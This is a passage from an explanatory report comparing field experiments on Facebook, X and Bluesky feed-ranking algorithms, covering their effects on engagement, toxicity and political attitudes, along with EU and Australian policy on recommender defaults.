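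The two teams also measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news sites, while Guess and colleagues counted every post by accounts with at least two reports against them. A surge of election rumours could have hidden part of the effect of the changes, in which case 24% is too low.

Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the original researchers stood by their conclusions but agreed that readers shouldn't extend their results to the algorithms Facebook used at other times. Meta replied that it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them widely. Meta funded the research and supplied 12 of its co-authors, though it had no right to approve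 the results before publication. Wagner has called the studies rigorous but said that Meta's control of the agenda reduced the researchers' independence.

The dispute is mainly about content, but it also weakens the finding on attitudes. If the emergency changes made the usual feed less polarising than normal, they could have hidden a benefit of the chronological feed. Nobody can check this because no group in the trial kept the normal ranking throughout.

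### Switching X's algorithm on

The 2020 trials switched off a ranking that people had already used for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested switching it on. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they randomly assigned American users to either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and the rest on the algorithmic feed, which was X's default.

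The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Affective polarisation means disliking the other party and its supporters while favouring one's own.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
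| All views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Life dissatisfaction | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first five effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant. A shift of 0.12 would move someone with median views to about the 55th percentile. The change seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

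A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each of the two feeds for some participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. Political activists had a larger share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one (27.3% versus 21.5%), and news organisations had a smaller share (11.3% versus 26.7%).

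Gauthier and colleagues think switching the algorithm off had no effect because people had already followed new accounts while it was on. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, their "Following" feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Someone who later switches the algorithm off still follows these accounts and keeps reading their posts. A chronological feed doesn't undo this feedback loop, because the algorithm has already influenced which accounts the person follows.

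Chance probably doesn't explain the asymmetry. If switching engagement ranking off reversed the effect of switching it on, the combined measure of attitudes should have dropped by about 0.12. The published estimate of +0.02 and its *p*-value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06, which excludes such a drop. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may respond differently from people who kept the default. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits didn't change the result, but the researchers couldn't adjust for unrecorded traits such as a wish for control.

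If this explanation is right, the 2020 trials could have found no effect on attitudes even if Facebook's ranking had influenced people in earlier years. But that isn't evidence that the ranking did influence them. Facebook's feed in 2020 relied heavily on friends, Groups and Pages, and people may rely less on an algorithm to choose their friends than to choose which activists to follow on X. Nobody has run the same "switching on" test on Facebook.

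### Three feeds on Bluesky

In both of these experiments, the researchers had to work with the platform's existing algorithm. Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so a team led by William Brady could design its own. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the trial, which appeared in Nature. The team randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to use one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and another was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", gave less space to people who post extremely often.

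Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and by nearly 80% after it. Users of the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts.

The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more. That comparison doesn't show whether people would prefer the diversified feed to a chronological one. Brady said in Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* that the design makes no top-down decision about content and only evens out how much different users are heard. But the university also describes lowering the probability of toxic posts. If the feed did that directly, someone had to decide what counts as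 toxic.

The engagement feed in the trial didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, which is surprising for a feed that ranks by predicted engagement. A commercial platform has far more data and computing power, so its ranking would probably raise engagement more and might also select different content. The trial is therefore good evidence of what an engagement target tends to favour, but weaker evidence of how strongly a particular platform's feed favours it.

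### Changing part of a ranked feed

A chronological feed changes the amounts of many kinds of content at once, and the effects of those changes can cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content. Experiments that change the amount of just one kind of post are easier to interpret.

In the summer of 2022, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues asked 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube to install a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen part of the group. One of the researchers explains in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that a model scored each text from 0 to 1 and the extension hid anything that scored 0.2 or higher. A score of 0.2 means that two in ten people are predicted to find the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

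People whose extension hid toxic content spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, and saw and clicked on fewer ads. A combined measure of engagement on all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. They partly made up for this by spending more time on other social media, such as Reddit. A platform that removes toxic posts may therefore lose advertising revenue to competitors that keep them.

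The lost time doesn't mean people were worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Some of the toxic posts also raised the amount of money people said they would want for reading similar posts again. So toxic posts can attract clicks from people who would rather not read them.

Researchers from the 2020 project also tested two partial changes to Facebook's feed. Removing reshared posts cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants also knew less about the news, because reshares include reliable reporting too. Their daily time on Facebook fell by only about 5%, from 73% above the average American user's to 64% above it. In the other test, researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by a third and found no measurable effect on eight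 attitudes chosen in advance.

Attitudes did change when researchers targeted hostile posts directly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers' software moved them up or down in the feed. This changed affective polarisation, which three months of a chronological feed on Facebook and seven weeks of one on X had not. A small change in ranking that targets the relevant posts can affect an attitude more than a large change that only slightly affects those posts.

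### Why the results differ

The table compares the four main experiments. The X column covers only people who switched the algorithm on, and the Bluesky column compares the engagement feed with the chronological one unless otherwise noted.

| | Facebook, 2020 | X, 2023 | Bluesky, 2024 | Toxicity extension, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 23,000 | 1,206 | 2,000 in three groups | 742 |
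| Length | 3 months | 7 weeks | 8 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Change | Usual ranking to chronological | Chronological to usual ranking | Engagement ranking | Hiding toxic posts and comments |
| Time or engagement | About 21% less time | Engagement up 0.14 SD | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing | About 9% less time on Facebook |
| Content | Less incivility, more politics, more untrustworthy sources | More activists and entertainment, less news | More outrage and politics | Less toxicity, same mix of topics |
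| Satisfaction | No headline result | No significant change in life satisfaction | Less enjoyment than with the diversified feed after the election | Mixed effects in a separate survey |
| Attitudes | No significant change | More conservative by 0.12 SD | Network seemed more hostile to the other party | No headline result |

The results are more consistent than they first appear. Facebook's ranked feed contained more incivility than a chronological one, and Bluesky's engagement feed contained more outrage. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, Twitter's engagement timeline contained more anger than the chronological one. In the comparisons that included a commercial ranking, that ranking also kept people more engaged.

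The findings on content differ mainly on quality. Facebook's ranking reduced untrustworthy content, while X's reduced posts from news organisations. Neither platform ranked purely by engagement, so switching the ranking off also removed whatever else engineers had added. On Facebook, that included penalties for misinformation, which were unusually strict in late 2020. The Facebook trial therefore measured the combined effect of removing an engagement target and the protections against its side effects.

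The results also depend on when a study is run. On Bluesky, the amplification of outrage and politics roughly doubled after the election, so a trial that ended on election day would have found a much smaller effect. X has since replaced the ranking system that Gauthier and colleagues tested, so the political lean they found in 2023 may now be larger, smaller or absent.

### The bias of a chronological feed

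A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, although people often treat it as neutral. Suppose someone follows 50 accounts, of which 49 post once a day and one posts 40 times. The busy account then accounts for 40 of the day's 89 posts, or 45% of the feed. If it doubles its output, its share rises to 62%, even if its posts are no better and the reader is no more interested in them.

A ranked feed can limit how much frequent posters dominate, for example by lowering the score of each further post by the same author, as X does. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that Facebook's content was especially unsuited to chronological order. The feed draws on every Page, Group and friend a person is connected to, and a chronological list doesn't penalize hyperactive attention seekers. The article concludes that a chronological feed isn't a reasonable alternative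 to ranking.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) presents a model of Twitter in which one parameter, γ (gamma), sets how strongly an account's visibility depends on how often it posts. At γ = 1, visibility is proportional to the number of posts, as in a chronological list. At γ = 0.5, an account that posts 100 times as often gets only about ten times the visibility. When the researchers fitted the model to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022, γ stayed below 1, which suggests that something, probably the ranking, limited the visibility of the most frequent posters.

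The choice of comparison therefore affects how we read a result. Posts from news organisations make up 26.7% of X's chronological feed but 11.3% of its algorithmic feed. The algorithm may be demoting news, or the chronological feed may give news organisations more space than readers would choose, because they tend to post many times a day. The experiment measures the difference between the two feeds but doesn't show which is closer to what people value.

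### When everyone's feed changes

In all of these trials, researchers changed the feeds of a small part of the audience, while everyone else stayed on the usual system, including the friends whose posts the participants read. Iyer notes that participants in the 2020 trial often saw posts by people who still had ranked feeds. If ranked feeds make people angrier and angry people share angrier posts, some of the ranking's influence would have reached the chronological group.

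Time spent could also fall further if everyone switched. Suppose a chronological feed directly cuts each person's activity by 20%, and that each 1% drop in other people's activity cuts it by a further 0.3%, because there are fewer posts and replies to come back for. If the total drop is *f* per cent, then

f = 20 + 0.3f

so *f* is about 29%. A trial with a few thousand people would find only the direct 20%. The 0.3 is invented, and the true figure could be close to zero. Other effects would work in the opposite direction. Some people in the 2020 trial moved to TikTok and YouTube, which still had ranked feeds, and they might have stayed put if those apps had switched as well.

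The toxicity study found evidence of such knock-on effects. People who saw less toxicity wrote less toxic posts themselves, even though the extension never hid their own posts. If a platform made the change for everyone, each person would benefit from other people's milder posts as well as from the change itself.

The study also found that the platforms' models didn't adapt to the people in the trial. Throughout the six weeks, the platforms kept selecting as much toxic content for these users as for everyone else. Hiding toxic posts meant that people interacted with fewer of them, so a model trained on that behaviour might have started to offer fewer. But a few hundred people add almost nothing to a log of billions of impressions, so the trial couldn't show what a model would learn if everyone's behaviour changed.

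The largest effect these trials miss is probably the one on creators. As in an ordinary A/B test, creators had little reason to change their posts for a few thousand people, so the chronological groups read posts by people who were still competing for engagement. If a whole platform switched to chronological feeds, creators would have less reason to provoke people and a new reason to post more often. Small trials can't show which change would matter more.

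Simulation is one way to study what would happen if everyone switched. Pisani and colleagues modelled how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets. They first checked that the model could reproduce the real debate. Its monthly averages correlated with the actual ones at 0.86 for retweets per user, 0.85 for the variety of accounts each user retweeted, and 0.61 for segregation (how far the audience was split into separate groups).

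They then gave all the simulated users a chronological feed. In every month, users retweeted a wider range of accounts and segregation fell, while engagement dropped modestly. Warnings about manipulation techniques and reminders to think about accuracy each left segregation almost unchanged. The researchers also designed a ranking change that increased variety and engagement and reduced segregation, but its effects on variety and segregation were only about a tenth as large as the chronological feed's.

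This suggests that a chronological feed could change the structure of a debate even if a trial finds no change in individual attitudes. But the model takes the posts of politicians and news outlets from the historical record, so it too leaves out how creators would respond. It also counts only retweets, and assumes that nobody retweets an account they didn't retweet the month before.

### What European law requires

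The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, includes two rules on ranking. Article 27 requires all but the smallest platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most important criteria, explain why some matter more than others, and describe any options people have to change the parameters. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behaviour.

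None of the experiments tested whether explanations change what people do or see. Readers may learn little about how the ranking works in practice from a list of parameters, as X's published weights show. Explanations may be more useful to researchers. Bagchi and colleagues think the Act could support independent audits if regulators enforce it properly, and they want platforms to disclose major ranking changes. Such disclosure would have revealed the problem in the 2020 trial much earlier.

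The experiments provide more evidence about the option without profiling. X already had a chronological feed in 2023, and about a quarter of the participants were using it when the study began. Such an option therefore mainly reaches people who look for it, much like the topic controls that platforms offer. People who choose it can expect a different feed and will probably spend less time on it. Switching is unlikely to undo past influence, because they will still follow the same accounts.

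The rule also doesn't require a chronological feed. A platform could presumably comply by showing everyone in a country the same list of most-clicked posts. That list would use no profiling but would still rank by engagement, so it could keep the outrage seen in the Bluesky trial while losing the benefits of personalisation.

### Australia's plan for defaults

Australia's government wants to go further and make algorithmic feeds opt-in. This was still a plan on 8 September 2026, when Hutchinson wrote in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026) that the government was moving ahead with it. Meta and other companies have long argued that people say they prefer feeds without an algorithm but use them less. The 2020 trials support the claim that people use them less, though Hutchinson asks whether less scrolling would be a bad thing.

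Turning the algorithm off by default would reach many more people than offering the choice to turn it off. Most participants in the X study were on the default feed, but they may have liked it, and platforms would have a strong incentive to persuade Australians to switch the algorithm back on. The X results also suggest that a default would matter most for new users, who haven't yet followed the accounts an algorithm would promote. Existing users would most likely spend less time on the platform and see less incivility. On Facebook, they might also see more untrustworthy content if the chronological feed lacked the penalties that the ranked feed applies.

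These predictions are based on data from American users, mostly around elections, and on trials in which creators had no reason to adapt. Hutchinson's article describes the Australian move as a possible test for other countries. The move could show how creators respond when a whole country's feeds change, but if every account switches on the same day, researchers will have no comparison group. Introducing the default in randomly chosen regions at different times would give them one for a few months, although posts would still travel between regions.
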